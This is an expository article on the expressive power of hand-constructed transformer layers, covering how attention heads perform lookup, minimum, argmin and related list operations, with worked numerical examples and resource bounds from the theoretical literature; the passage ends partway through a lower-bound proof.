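# What Transformer Layers Can Compute: Selection, Argmin and Sorting

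## What a transformer layer does and what it means to implement an algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, updates those vectors in a series of layers, and computes an output from the final vectors. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model now uses it. Training on data normally sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, but a person can also set them by hand so that the network carries out a known procedure. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard recipes for doing so.

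Elementary list operations, such as looking up an item or finding the smallest one, are a natural place to start because the right answers are obvious and the ordinary algorithms have well-known running times to compare against. The list 7, 3, 9, 4 is enough to illustrate most of the important points.

### From a list to vectors

Each item of the list is a token. The first step gives every token a vector of d numbers, which is the sum of two parts: a word embedding, which depends on the token, and a position embedding, which depends on where the token stands. In a trained model both are opaque strings of numbers. In a hand-built one they can be as plain as one likes. Let the first coordinate hold the item, the second its position, the third a constant 1, and leave the fourth blank for later use. The list then becomes

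(7, 1, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1, 0), (9, 3, 1, 0), (4, 4, 1, 0).

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) prove in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* that a transformer layer without a position coordinate or a mask is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs in the same way. This doesn't matter if the task is to find the smallest item, but if the task is to find its position, the answer is 2, which can't be determined from the items alone. The original transformer encoded positions with sines and cosines of different frequencies. Theorists often prefer simpler choices, such as the position i itself, i/n for a list of length n, or 1/i.

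### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between positions. It applies three matrices to the vector at each position and so produces a query, a key and a value there. To update one position, the head takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key at every position j. This number is the score sⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

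wⱼ = exp(βsⱼ) / (exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ of the values. The factor β is the inverse temperature. The textbook formula instead divides the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, but multiplying the query matrix by a constant rescales the scores in the same way, so one can treat β as part of that matrix.

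Suppose the values are the items 7, 3, 9, 4 and the scores are 0, 0, 1, 0. With β = 0 every position gets the same weight and the output is the average, 5.75. With β = 1 it is 6.73, with β = 5 it is 8.91, and with β = 10 it is 8.9994. As β grows, the output approaches 9, the item with the highest score. How close it gets depends on β times the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest (here 1).

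It never quite arrives, because an exponential is never zero. This makes exact proofs awkward, so theorists often replace softmax attention with an idealisation. In unique hard attention, all the weight goes to a single highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule, leftmost or rightmost, breaks ties. In average-hard attention, all the highest-scoring positions share the weight equally. The two agree as long as there are no ties. With scores 1, 0, 1, 0 on the same list, leftmost unique hard attention returns 7, rightmost returns 9, and average-hard attention returns 8, which is not on the list at all. Softmax tends to the average-hard answer as β grows, a point that Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, put in the language of physics: average-hard attention is the low-temperature limit. (The names in older papers are a trap. "Hard attention"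 has meant either idealisation, depending on the paper, and "saturated attention" is another name for the average-hard kind.)

Uniform attention is the β = 0 case. Setting the query and key matrices to zero makes all scores equal, so the head returns a plain average. This complicates constructions that need to count, because they need the sum. In the example, the head returns 5.75, while the sum is 23. The Notre Dame lecture notes *Transformers* (2024) describe a Turing machine simulation with the same problem, where a running total comes out divided by the number of positions and the next layer has to undo the division.

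A layer usually runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs. Many models, including those that generate text, also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever position j comes after the position that the head is updating, so the attention weight there is exactly zero. On the example list, position 2 can then use only 7 and 3, and an answer that depends on the whole list can be computed only at position 4 or later.

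### The running sum and the feed-forward layer

The layer adds the output of the heads to the vector already at each position, and the feed-forward layer that comes next adds its own output to the result. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which many researchers call the residual stream. Hand-built constructions typically write only into coordinates that are still zero. Yang and colleagues compare the outcome to a straight-line program, since each layer sets a few variables that never change afterward and that every later layer can read.

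The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. For a vector x it computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), coordinate by coordinate. If one position holds both 7 and 3, one hidden unit can compute ReLU(7 − 3) = 4 and another ReLU(3 − 7) = 0, and the pair then records which number is larger and by how much. But both numbers have to be at the same position first, and only attention can bring them there.

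Real transformers also rescale the vectors between these steps (layer normalisation). Many constructions leave this out for simplicity, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that layer normalisation can drastically change what the architecture can compute, depending on how one models it.

### The tasks and what they cost

Six tasks cover most of what people mean by elementary list operations.

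| Task | Question about 7, 3, 9, 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which item is at position 3? | 9 |
| Minimum | What is the smallest item? | 3 |
| Argmin | At which position is the smallest item? | 2 |
| Successor query | What is the smallest item larger than 4? | 7 |
| Rank | How many items are smaller than 7? | 2 |
| Sorting | What is the list in increasing order? | 3, 4, 7, 9 |

The definitions assume that all items differ. With duplicates, argmin needs a tie-breaking rule, and so does rank if each item is to have its own place in the sorted list. A successor query for 9 has no answer here, so a construction also needs a convention for that case. Some tasks can be solved using others. The ranks of the four items are 2, 0, 3, 1, which determine the sorted order. The order can also be found by taking the minimum and then repeatedly querying for the successor.

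Four quantities measure the resources a construction uses: the depth (the number of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part), the number of heads in a layer, the embedding dimension d (the number of coordinates at each position), and the precision (the number of bits that store each coordinate). Kolaitis and Sengupta keep the depth and the number of heads constant as the list grows, but let d and the precision depend on the list's length n. The same matrices apply at every position and can process a list of any length, so n is not a parameter of the network.

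Precision is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose the attention weights have eight binary digits after the point. A uniform head over 1,024 items should give each a weight of 1/1024, but the smallest positive number in that format is 1/256, so every weight rounds to zero and the head outputs zero instead of the average. Any fixed number of bits fails this way once the list is long enough. Strobl and colleagues report that many theorists therefore let the number of bits grow like log n, where n is the length of the list. Precision and the kind of attention also determine which circuits can simulate a transformer. AC0 circuits, which have fixed depth and polynomial size, can simulate transformers with unique hard attention. Softmax attention with about log n bits can be simulated in TC0, which adds gates that take a majority vote.

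### Three claims that sound alike

"A transformer can sort" could mean three very different things that are easy to confuse. It could mean that for every length there are some weights that sort lists up to that length, that a single set of weights sorts lists of every length, or that training finds such weights.

The weakest claim is that suitable weights exist for each input length. There are only 10,000 lists of four one-digit numbers, so a big enough network could store all the answers in a table without running anything worth calling an algorithm. If the weights can depend on the length in any way, a family of networks can even "solve" a problem that no algorithm can. For example, the weights for length N could include a bit that records whether the Nth computer program ever halts. Yang and colleagues therefore report how the number of parameters grows with the maximum length N, and prefer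 constructions whose weights a computer can compute quickly.

One set of weights for all lengths is closer to the ordinary meaning of "algorithm". Many published constructions fall in between, with fixed weights but position embeddings or precision that change with n. Strobl and colleagues argue that the distinction matters even though every real model has a maximum length, because that maximum keeps growing and some theoretical limits seem to affect quite short inputs. Their example is parity, the question of whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that transformers can recognise parity for all lengths, and in experiments they failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

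A transformer can learn an algorithm only if suitable weights exist, but their existence does not guarantee that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy, probably because predictions of easiness tend to rest on handcrafted constructions that training may not find. For example, the TC0 account counts parity as easy, yet small transformers could not even fit their training data on it. The obstacle seems to be optimisation rather than a limit on what the architecture can represent.

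In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) considered a perfect learner that receives the correct label for every string up to some length. They asked how large that length must be to guarantee that the learner is right at all lengths. They worked with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting whose programs translate into transformers. No algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a limit on program size alone, even for programs of depth two. For fixed-precision transformers, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the program. These results describe the worst case over a whole class of programs, so they don't rule out length generalization on any particular task, such as finding a minimum.

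### Why "transformers can approximate anything" settles little

In 2019 Yun and colleagues proved that transformers with trainable position encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, on a closed and bounded domain, as closely as one likes. Each layer needs only two heads of size one and four hidden units in the feed-forward part, whatever the values of n and d. But the network can need a very large number of layers, so the theorem does not make the preceding discussion moot.

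The proof has three stages. Feed-forward layers first round every coordinate to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then compute a "contextual mapping", which gives each position a number that depends on its own item and the entire list, and that no other item in any other list shares. Finally, more feed-forward layers act essentially as a giant lookup table that translates each of these numbers into the desired output.

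The middle stage consists of selecting maxima and minima. Its building block is the selective shift, which takes two thresholds b and b′, moves the items between them up by a multiple of (largest item − smallest item), and leaves the rest unchanged. Two heads with hard attention are enough to implement this. In the first head, position j's score for position k is zₖ(zⱼ − b), where zⱼ and zₖ are the items at those positions. The largest item gets the highest score if zⱼ is above b, and the smallest does if zⱼ is below b, so the head retrieves the largest or smallest item accordingly. The second head does the same with b′. Subtracting the second output from the first gives the maximum minus the minimum for items between the thresholds and zero for the rest.

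Scale the example list down to 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and take δ = 0.1. The construction uses one layer for each grid value, from the lowest up, and multiplies each shift by 1/δ = 10. The first item to move is 0.3, which rises by 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) to 6.3. Then 0.4 rises by 10 × (6.3 − 0.4) to 59.4. After that 0.7 goes to 587.7, and 0.9 goes to 5,868.9. This final number is a kind of fingerprint, because no other set of four different grid values ends with the same maximum. One more layer adds a large multiple of it to every position, and each position then carries information about the whole list. (The fingerprint ignores the order of the items. The position encodings bring the order back in.)

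With one coordinate per item, this takes 1/δ + 1 = 11 attention layers, which is manageable. With d coordinates it takes (1/δ)^d + 1, which is 1,001 layers for three coordinates and more than ten billion for ten. The table at the end needs far more, on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn)/n! layers. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,700 for the four-item example and about 8 × 10²² for twenty items on a grid of a hundred values. The table's figures are for functions that treat all orderings alike; for functions that depend on order, the division by n! disappears. Yun and colleagues show that no construction of this kind can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case, because an arbitrary function on the grid amounts to that many separate facts to store.

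Because the theorem covers arbitrary functions, it cannot distinguish easy tasks from hopeless ones. Its construction stores the answers to "what is the minimum?" just as it would store the values of a random function, and needs a network of the same size for both. The theorem also fixes n in advance, so it is an instance of the weakest of the three claims. It measures closeness as an average over inputs, so the network can still be wrong on a small share of them. For argmin, the errors would fall near ties, where the answer changes abruptly. For example, when the last item of 7, 3, 9, 4 drops below 3, the answer changes from position 2 to position 4. Yun and colleagues doubt that practical transformers, with their fixed depth, implement exact contextual mappings.

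Newer universality results mostly reduce one resource requirement by increasing another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that two layers of softmax attention with added linear maps suffice, without feed-forward layers. The depth is small, but the first layer uses d heads for every point of a grid over all possible inputs, which means 10,000 heads for four one-digit numbers. The second layer then uses softmax with a large β to pick the grid point nearest to the input and return the answer stored for it. This is an impractical way to find the smallest of four numbers. For the minimum, as for rank or sorting, the useful question is how slowly the four resource requirements can grow with the length of the list.

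## How one attention head picks out one item

A single attention head can look up an item. The query encodes what to find, and the key at each position encodes what that position holds. With suitable encodings, the score is highest where the query and key match, so softmax puts most of the weight there and the head outputs something close to that position's value. The value can encode different information from the key, so a head can find an item and return its position, or return the item at a given position.

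### Lookup by content and by position

Suppose an attention head has to find the position of the 9 in 7, 3, 9, 4. A one-hot code represents each digit by ten coordinates, with a 1 in the digit's own place and 0 in the other nine. The query is the code for 9, and the keys are the codes for 7, 3, 9 and 4. Two one-hot codes have dot product 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, so the scores are 0, 0, 1, 0. The values are the positions 1, 2, 3, 4. With β = 10, position 3 gets a weight of 0.9999 and the head outputs 2.9999.

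One-hot codes would work for positions too, but they need a coordinate for every position. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a construction that needs only two coordinates. To look up position t, it gives position j the score 2tj − j², which is the dot product of the query (2t, −1) and the key (j, j²). The score equals t² − (j − t)², so it peaks at j = t. For t = 3, the scores on the example list are 5, 8, 9, 8. The values are now the items, and the head outputs 8.93 with β = 5 and 8.9995 with β = 10.

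Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on the distance between the two. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, show that one head with a two-dimensional rotary encoding can do either kind of lookup up to a fixed maximum length. For lookup by position, all keys are the same vector, and the query for "two steps back" starts at an angle that the rotation cancels exactly for the key two steps back. They found much the same arrangement of queries and keys in a small trained model.

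They also found that models could handle longer inputs when the task needed only lookup by content. Simple geometry suggests why. If n distances share one circle, some two of them lie at most 2π/n apart, so the margin for unit vectors is at most 1 − cos(2π/n), or about 20/n². At n = 1,000 that is 0.00002. (Real heads combine several rotation speeds, which helps.)

### How sharp the attention has to be

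Call the highest score s and suppose that every other score is at most s − γ, where γ is the margin. Before normalisation the top position has weight e^(βs), and each of the other n − 1 positions has at most e^(β(s − γ)). Dividing the top weight by the total gives

weight on the top item ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βγ)).

A weight of 1 − ε is therefore guaranteed when

βγ ≥ ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε).

To guarantee 99% of the weight (ε = 0.01), βγ has to be about 6.8 for ten items, 11.5 for a thousand and 18.4 for a million, so the required value grows slowly with the number of items. If βγ stays at 6.8, the guaranteed weight falls from 99% at ten items to 47% at a thousand. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) calls this effect dispersion.

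*Sessa* (2026) proves the slightly simpler condition βγ ≥ ln((n − 1)/ε). A model can meet it by lengthening its queries and keys, because making both ten times longer has the same effect as multiplying β by 100.

The condition covers the worst case, in which all n − 1 other items score exactly γ below the top item, as happens with one-hot codes. In the parabola construction, at most two positions score 1 below the top item, two more score 4 below, two more score 9 below, and so on. Their combined weight stays bounded however long the list is, and β = 5.3 is enough to put 99% of the weight on the top item at any length. However, the keys contain j², which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to store. Scaling the scores to fit a fixed range instead would shrink the margin to about 1/n².

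Hayase and Karakida turn this observation into a general rule in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026). Let N(t) be the number of positions whose score is within t of the highest, counting the top position itself. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all t > 0. As the list gets longer, the difference between the top two weights vanishes if β grows more slowly than this value, and one position ends up with all the weight if β grows faster. For one-hot codes, N jumps from 1 to n at t = 1, so the critical value is ln n. For the parabola, it is ln 3, about 1.1, at every length. Published rules for raising β with length range from (log n)^(1/2) to (log n)^2, and Hayase and Karakida trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how scores are distributed near the highest one.

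Softer attention can be better when it is uncertain which token matters. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study a task where the answer depends on one token, and the model has only noisy evidence about which one. The best prediction weights each token by the probability that it is the relevant one. Under their assumptions, these probabilities have exactly the form of softmax weights, so a softmax head with the right finite β achieves the lowest possible error. Linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a linear function, can't achieve it. A head that put all its weight on the top-scoring token would ignore the chance that another token is the relevant one. List algorithms usually involve no such uncertainty, so a hard choice is better for them.

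### When softmax can imitate hard attention

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes each output of a softmax transformer by at most a constant times 1/n, provided the weights are fixed, the position embeddings are bounded, and the feed-forward and other per-position steps can't magnify small differences without limit. In a single head, bounded scores limit the top item's margin over the others, so with a fixed β the most weight it can get shrinks as n grows. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 10, the top item among a million can get at most about 2% of the weight.

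This makes it hard to chain steps together, because a layer that needs a clear 0 or 1 as input can't easily use two answers that differ by 1/n. Hard attention doesn't have this limit, since the choice of a single symbol can determine the whole output.

Yang and colleagues explain that each known way around Hahn's result drops one of its assumptions. One can let β grow with n, or let the position embeddings grow, as the j² in the parabola construction does. One can also use layer normalisation, which can amplify small differences. Rounding the outputs works too, but at a fixed depth it takes a feed-forward network whose width grows like a power of n, because a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function and rounding to log n bits needs a separate piece for each of about n possible results.

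For growing β, they prove a general result. Take any transformer with average-hard attention whose margin on inputs of length n is at least γ, and replace its attention with softmax while keeping all the weights. The outputs then agree to within any chosen error of the form 1/n^c, provided β is of order

(1/γ) · log(nx/γ),

where x is the largest entry in the initial vectors (or 1, if that is larger). Published constructions typically have margins of 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n³. With a margin of 1/n² and entries that grow no faster than a power of n, β has to be of order n² log n, which is a lot more than the log n of the one-hot lookup.

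The proof has to control two errors. The total attention weight on the wrong positions is at most 2ne^(−βγ), which shrinks as β grows. But if earlier layers have left the scores wrong by δ, the weights can shift by up to 4βδ, which grows with β. Since the first error falls exponentially in β and the second grows only linearly at each layer, a large enough β can control both. The constant in the bound still grows exponentially with the number of layers. When the answer is yes or no, an easier fix is a feed-forward layer that maps every value below 1/4 to 0 and every value above 3/4 to 1, which removes the error before the next layer.

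### Ties

If the last item of the example were 3 instead, the list would be 7, 3, 9, 3, and a lookup for the position of the value 3 would give scores of 0, 1, 0, 1. Average-hard attention and softmax with a large β both split the weight between positions 2 and 4 and return their average, 3, which is the position of the 9.

Adding a small bonus that increases with position makes the head select the rightmost match. Yang and colleagues add j/(2n) to scores that differ by at least 1 unless they are tied. The bonus never exceeds 1/2, so it breaks ties without changing the order of unequal scores. In the example, the scores become 0.125, 1.25, 0.375 and 1.5. Subtracting the same term instead selects the leftmost match.

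The drawback is that neighbouring tied positions now differ by only 1/(2n), so β has to grow in proportion to n. Yang and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect slower growth to suffice, because the model has to offset Hahn's factor of 1/n somewhere to produce a fixed-size difference in the output. If the model generates text from left to right and the final length isn't available, it can use −1/j as the bonus. Neighbouring values of 1/j differ by only about 1/j², so β then has to grow like n².

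Ties are a problem only when the head should return something that differs between the tied items, such as their positions. *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (2026) uses one softmax head to find the smallest overlap (number of shared 1s) between a given vector of 0s and 1s and the vectors in a list. With β = ln(n/ε), the error is below ε no matter how many vectors tie, because tied vectors have the same overlap and averaging equal overlaps doesn't change the value.

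### Testing equality with layer normalisation

One-hot codes work for a small, fixed set of items, but they fail for numbers that the transformer has computed by uniform attention, which returns averages instead of sums. For example, a count of 2 appears as 2/3 at position 3 and as 2/4 at position 4, so comparing these values directly would make equal counts look different.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. Position i holds the count x in the form x/i, and it can also obtain 1/i. It forms the vector

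(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and rescales the vector to length 1. The mean is already zero, because the second half mirrors the first. The rescaling cancels the factor 1/i, so positions 3 and 4 both end up with (0.632, 0.316, −0.632, −0.316) for a count of 2. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise. Using the vectors as queries and keys, a head can find the positions that hold a given count.

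The construction needs a small change to the usual architecture, because layer normalisation normally acts on the whole vector and here it must act on a chosen part. Its margins are also very small. The dot product is 0.990 for counts of 2 and 3 and 0.99994 for 9 and 10, and in general the margin between k and k + 1 is roughly 1/(2k⁴). Merrill and Sabharwal assume average-hard attention, where any positive margin is enough. For softmax, the condition above implies that β would have to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the largest count.

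If several positions match, the head averages their values. Merrill and Sabharwal add a position-dependent term so that the head selects the most recent match instead. A head always returns some average, even if no key matches, so they also have it copy the key along with the value. The next step compares the copied key with the query and ignores the value if the two differ.

### How many coordinates a lookup needs

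When n is large, a lookup over n items needs far fewer than n coordinates. Each item can have its own random vector of m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m. A vector's dot product with itself is 1, while two different vectors are usually nearly orthogonal. A standard probability bound shows that if m exceeds 16 ln n, some choice of n such vectors keeps every dot product between different vectors below 1/2. So 111 coordinates are enough for a thousand items, and 222 are enough for a million.

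Binary codes, which write each position in binary with −1 in place of 0, are even smaller. The score drops by 2 for every bit that differs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses binary position codes and shows that rotary encodings can produce them with only about log log n bits of precision. The table compares the options for a thousand items, with all codes scaled to length 1. The last column gives the β that guarantees 99% of the weight, according to the worst-case condition.

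| Code | Coordinates | Margin | Sufficient β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a circle | 2 | 0.00002 | 580,000 |
| Binary | 10 | 0.2 | 58 |
| Random signs | 111 | 0.5 | 23 |
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 | 11.5 |

Using fewer coordinates reduces the margin, but the middle rows use few coordinates and still keep most of the margin. The binary code does even better than the table shows. Only ten other codes differ from the right one in a single bit, so β = 35 is enough.

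Selecting several items at once is harder. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies sparse averaging, where each position names q positions and should receive the average of their values. With q = 1, this is ordinary lookup. In the example list, a request for positions 1 and 3 should return 8, the average of 7 and 9.

They prove that one head can do this with a dimension of order q log n, plus the dimension of the values, and about log(n/ε) bits of precision for an error of ε. The keys are random sign vectors, as above. The proof uses a query whose dot product is exactly 1 with each chosen key and at most 1/2 in absolute value with every other key. Such a query exists for every set of q positions once the dimension is large enough. The sum of the chosen keys wouldn't quite work as the query, because small overlaps between keys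 would give the chosen positions slightly different scores, and the exponential would magnify the differences.

The result counts only the size of the attention head, not the size of the feed-forward network that first has to produce the right query. The proof treats that network as a lookup table with an entry for every possible set, which means about 2.6 × 10²³ entries for sets of ten positions out of a thousand. At a small scale, a head trained with q = 3 on 20 positions learned roughly the attention pattern used in the proof.

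With unlimited precision, the factor log n disappears, and the construction directly extends the parabola. The score −(j − 1)²(j − 3)² selects positions 1 and 3 because it is zero there and negative elsewhere. Multiplied out, and without its constant term, it is the dot product of the query (24, −22, 8, −1) and the key (j, j², j³, j⁴). The scores at positions 1 to 4 are then 9, 8, 9 and 0, and with β = 5 the head outputs 7.98. In general, selecting q positions takes 2q coordinates. The largest coordinate reaches n^(2q), which for ten positions out of a thousand is 10⁶⁰ and needs about 200 bits.

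Sanford and colleagues also show that the dimension times the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to q. In their argument, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a string of q bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. By a known theorem, they must exchange at least q bits in the worst case. Each place in the strings is given two list positions. The first has the value +1 if Bob's bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second always has the value −1. Alice requests the first position if her bit is 1 and the second if it is 0. The average of the requested values is exactly −1 if the strings share no 1, and at least −1 + 2/q if they do. Alice's string affects the head's output only through the query, so if a head could compute the average accurately enough, Alice could send Bob the query and he could work out the rest. The query must therefore contain at least about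 q bits.

### When many small heads can't replace one large head

The matrix that computes a head's scores has rank at most r, the number of coordinates in the head's queries and keys. Models usually split the embedding dimension d evenly among their heads, so adding heads lowers r. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) reported that adding heads this way eventually hurt performance, whereas adding heads of a fixed size kept helping. Since the original transformer, r has mostly stayed between 64 and 128, while d has grown from 512 to 8,192 in some LLaMA models.

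*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) uses nearest-neighbour lookup to show how much a head's rank r can matter. Given a list of unit vectors and a unit query vector y, the task is to return the vector x in the list closest to y. The squared distance is 2 − 2x·y, so the closest vector has the largest dot product with y. A single head with r = d can perform this lookup for lists of any length by using the dot product as its score.

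Low-rank heads do badly even when choosing between two vectors. If the permitted error shrinks like 1/d, the number of heads has to grow exponentially with d when r is small. For a fixed error ε, the number of heads has to grow like a power of d/r, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. In a variant where each position has a fixed bonus, even heads of rank 0.99d need either their number or the size of their output weights to be exponential in d − r. These bounds hold even if each head computes its attention weights by any function of y and an r-dimensional projection of the list, so a cleverer position encoding of the usual kind wouldn't help. Low-rank heads struggle because the right answer depends equally on all d directions, while each head has access to only a few.

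This is consistent with the lookups above, where the designer chooses the codes and can fit them into a few coordinates. The data here are given and use every direction.

With a second layer, low-rank heads can pick the closer of two vectors. A random rank-one head picks the closer vector slightly more than half the time, with an advantage of order 1/√d, so a majority vote over many such heads is almost always right. Amsel and colleagues attach a label to each vector so that the second layer can count the votes and retrieve the vector with the winning label. The number of heads is of order d³/ε², which is polynomial, but d³ is already 262,144 for d = 64. The construction works only for two vectors, and Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size, however deep, can pick the closest vector from lists of every length.

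Their experiments support this. They trained standard transformers to find the farthest of 16 vectors with d = 64, because the nearest vector to each would always have been itself. With one layer, only full-rank heads learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. The successful heads learned almost exactly the standard solution, with scores close to −c(x·y) and c above 1,000, so softmax behaved like hard attention. Adding layers reduced the gap between low-rank and full-rank heads but did not eliminate it.

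For a list of ordinary numbers, a head of rank two is enough to pick out the item x closest to a given number y. The score 2xy − x² is highest for that item and needs only two coordinates. With y = 6, the items 7, 3, 9 and 4 score 35, 27, 27 and 32, so the head returns 7.

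## Finding the minimum, the maximum and their positions in one layer

A head that finds the smallest item can use the same query for every list, because it only needs to give smaller items higher scores. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, work out a version of this for lists of n whole numbers between 1 and M. They also show that getting both the minimum and the maximum from the same head takes far more resources than getting either one alone.

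### One head for the minimum

The construction gives item x the score −ηx, where η acts as the inverse temperature. Different whole numbers differ by at least 1, so the margin before scaling is at least 1. Each item's value vector is a code of d entries, each +1 or −1, where d is 8 ln M rounded up. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory, guarantees M such codes, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of their places.

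The head outputs a weighted average of the codes of the items in the list. Setting η to ln(n(nd − 1)), rounded up, satisfies the sharpness condition from the previous section and gives the smallest item's code at least 1 − 1/(nd) of the weight. This holds even when the list has duplicates, since equal items have equal codes. A linear classifier with one weight vector for each possible answer then takes the dot product of each vector with the head's output and returns the answer with the largest result. The weight vectors are the same codes.

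For the numbers 7, 3, 9, 4 with M = 16, this gives d = 23 and η = 6. The scores are −42, −18, −54 and −24. The 4 gets e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, times the weight of the 3, and the 7 and 9 get almost none, so the 3 has a weight of about 0.9975. The classifier's result for the answer 3 is at least 22.8. Any other code agrees with the code for 3 in at most 17 of the 23 places, so the result for any other answer is at most about 11.1.

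The required d and η grow slowly. For a million items with values up to ten billion, d = 185 and η = 33 are enough. Changing the sign of the scores gives the maximum.

Two coordinates are enough. If the value vector is (x, 1), the head outputs (3.0025, 1) on the example. A classifier with weight vector (i, −i²/2) for answer i then returns 3, the whole number nearest to 3.0025, for the same reason that the parabola construction selects a position.

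### Returning the value, the position or an attached item

As in a lookup, the head can return something other than the items it compares. It outputs 3.0025 when the values are the items, and 2.005, which rounds to the argmin, when the values are the positions 1, 2, 3, 4. If the four numbers are prices and each position also holds a product code, the head can return the code of the cheapest product, with the other codes mixed in at a total weight of about 0.25%.

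One head can do all of this at once. The item, the position and the product code go into separate coordinates of the value vector, and the same weights apply to all of them. Argmin therefore needs a few more coordinates than the minimum, but no additional head. With a causal mask, the same head computes the running minimum 7, 3, 3, 3.

If the smallest item can occur twice, finding its position takes the same tie-breaking bonus as a lookup.

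Real numbers are harder because the margin can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the list is 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.31 and β = 100. The 0.3 gets 73% of the weight and the 0.31 gets 27%. The computed minimum is 0.3027, which is nearly right, but the computed position is 2.54, which rounds to 3, the position of the largest item. Putting 99% of the weight on the right position would take β = 460. Halving the gap between the two smallest items would double the required β, so no finite β works for every list of real numbers.

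The minimum value doesn't have this problem, because mixing in an item that is almost as small barely changes the result. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error for n items between 0 and 1. An item that exceeds the minimum by b raises the output by at most b·e^(−βb). This is at most 1/(eβ), reached at b = 1/β, so the total error is at most (n − 1)/(eβ). For a thousand items, β of about 37,000 keeps the error within 0.01.

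A sharper bound is ln(n)/β. It holds because softmax weights minimise the weighted average of the items minus 1/β times the entropy of the weights, and this entropy is at most ln n. By this bound, β = 691 is enough for the same thousand items.

### The minimum and the maximum together

Two heads can find the minimum and the maximum of the list, one with the scores −ηx and the other with ηx. On the example, they return 3 and 9.

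A single head has to use the same attention weights to find both the minimum and the maximum. With the scores −6x, the 9 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Replacing it with an 8 would change the output only in about the thirteenth decimal place, so the output contains almost no usable information about the maximum. Raising the weight of large items would make the maximum easier to recover but the minimum harder.

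Long value vectors avoid this problem. If each item's value vector is a one-hot code with M coordinates and attention is uniform, the output is a histogram of the list. For 7, 3, 9, 4, it has 1/4 in coordinates 3, 4, 7 and 9. To find the minimum, a linear classifier divides coordinate i by 4^i and returns the index of the largest result. A single 3 gives a larger result than three 4s. Multiplying by 4^i instead gives the maximum. For a longer list of n numbers, n replaces 4 as the base. But the value vectors now need M coordinates, which means ten billion for numbers up to ten billion, whereas each of two heads needs 185.

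Hsu and Xu prove that a single head can't avoid a large cost of this kind. If linear classifiers can read both the minimum and the maximum from one head's output, for every list of n whole numbers from 1 to M, then

d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min{⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋}.

Here d is the number of coordinates in each value vector, p is the number of binary digits after the point in each coordinate, ℓ is the maximum allowed length of a value vector, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The left-hand side is roughly the number of bits needed to store one value vector. The theorem puts no limit on the queries, keys or classifier weights.

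For n = 100,001 and M = 10¹⁰, the right-hand side is 50,000. Each of the two separate heads has d = 185, p = 0 and ℓ = √185, so its left-hand side is about 880. With the value vectors (x, 1), the left-hand side would be only about 70. For four items the bound is 1, which is trivial, so the bound matters only for long lists with a wide range of possible items. There is also a gap between the bound, which grows at most like √M, and the histogram, which uses M coordinates.

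The proof uses the attention weights α₁, …, α_M that the numbers 1 to M receive before normalisation. Erdős and Szekeres proved that any sequence of (N − 1)² + 1 numbers contains a subsequence of N numbers that either never falls or never rises. So about √M of the whole numbers from 1 to M have weights that either never fall or never rise as the numbers get larger.

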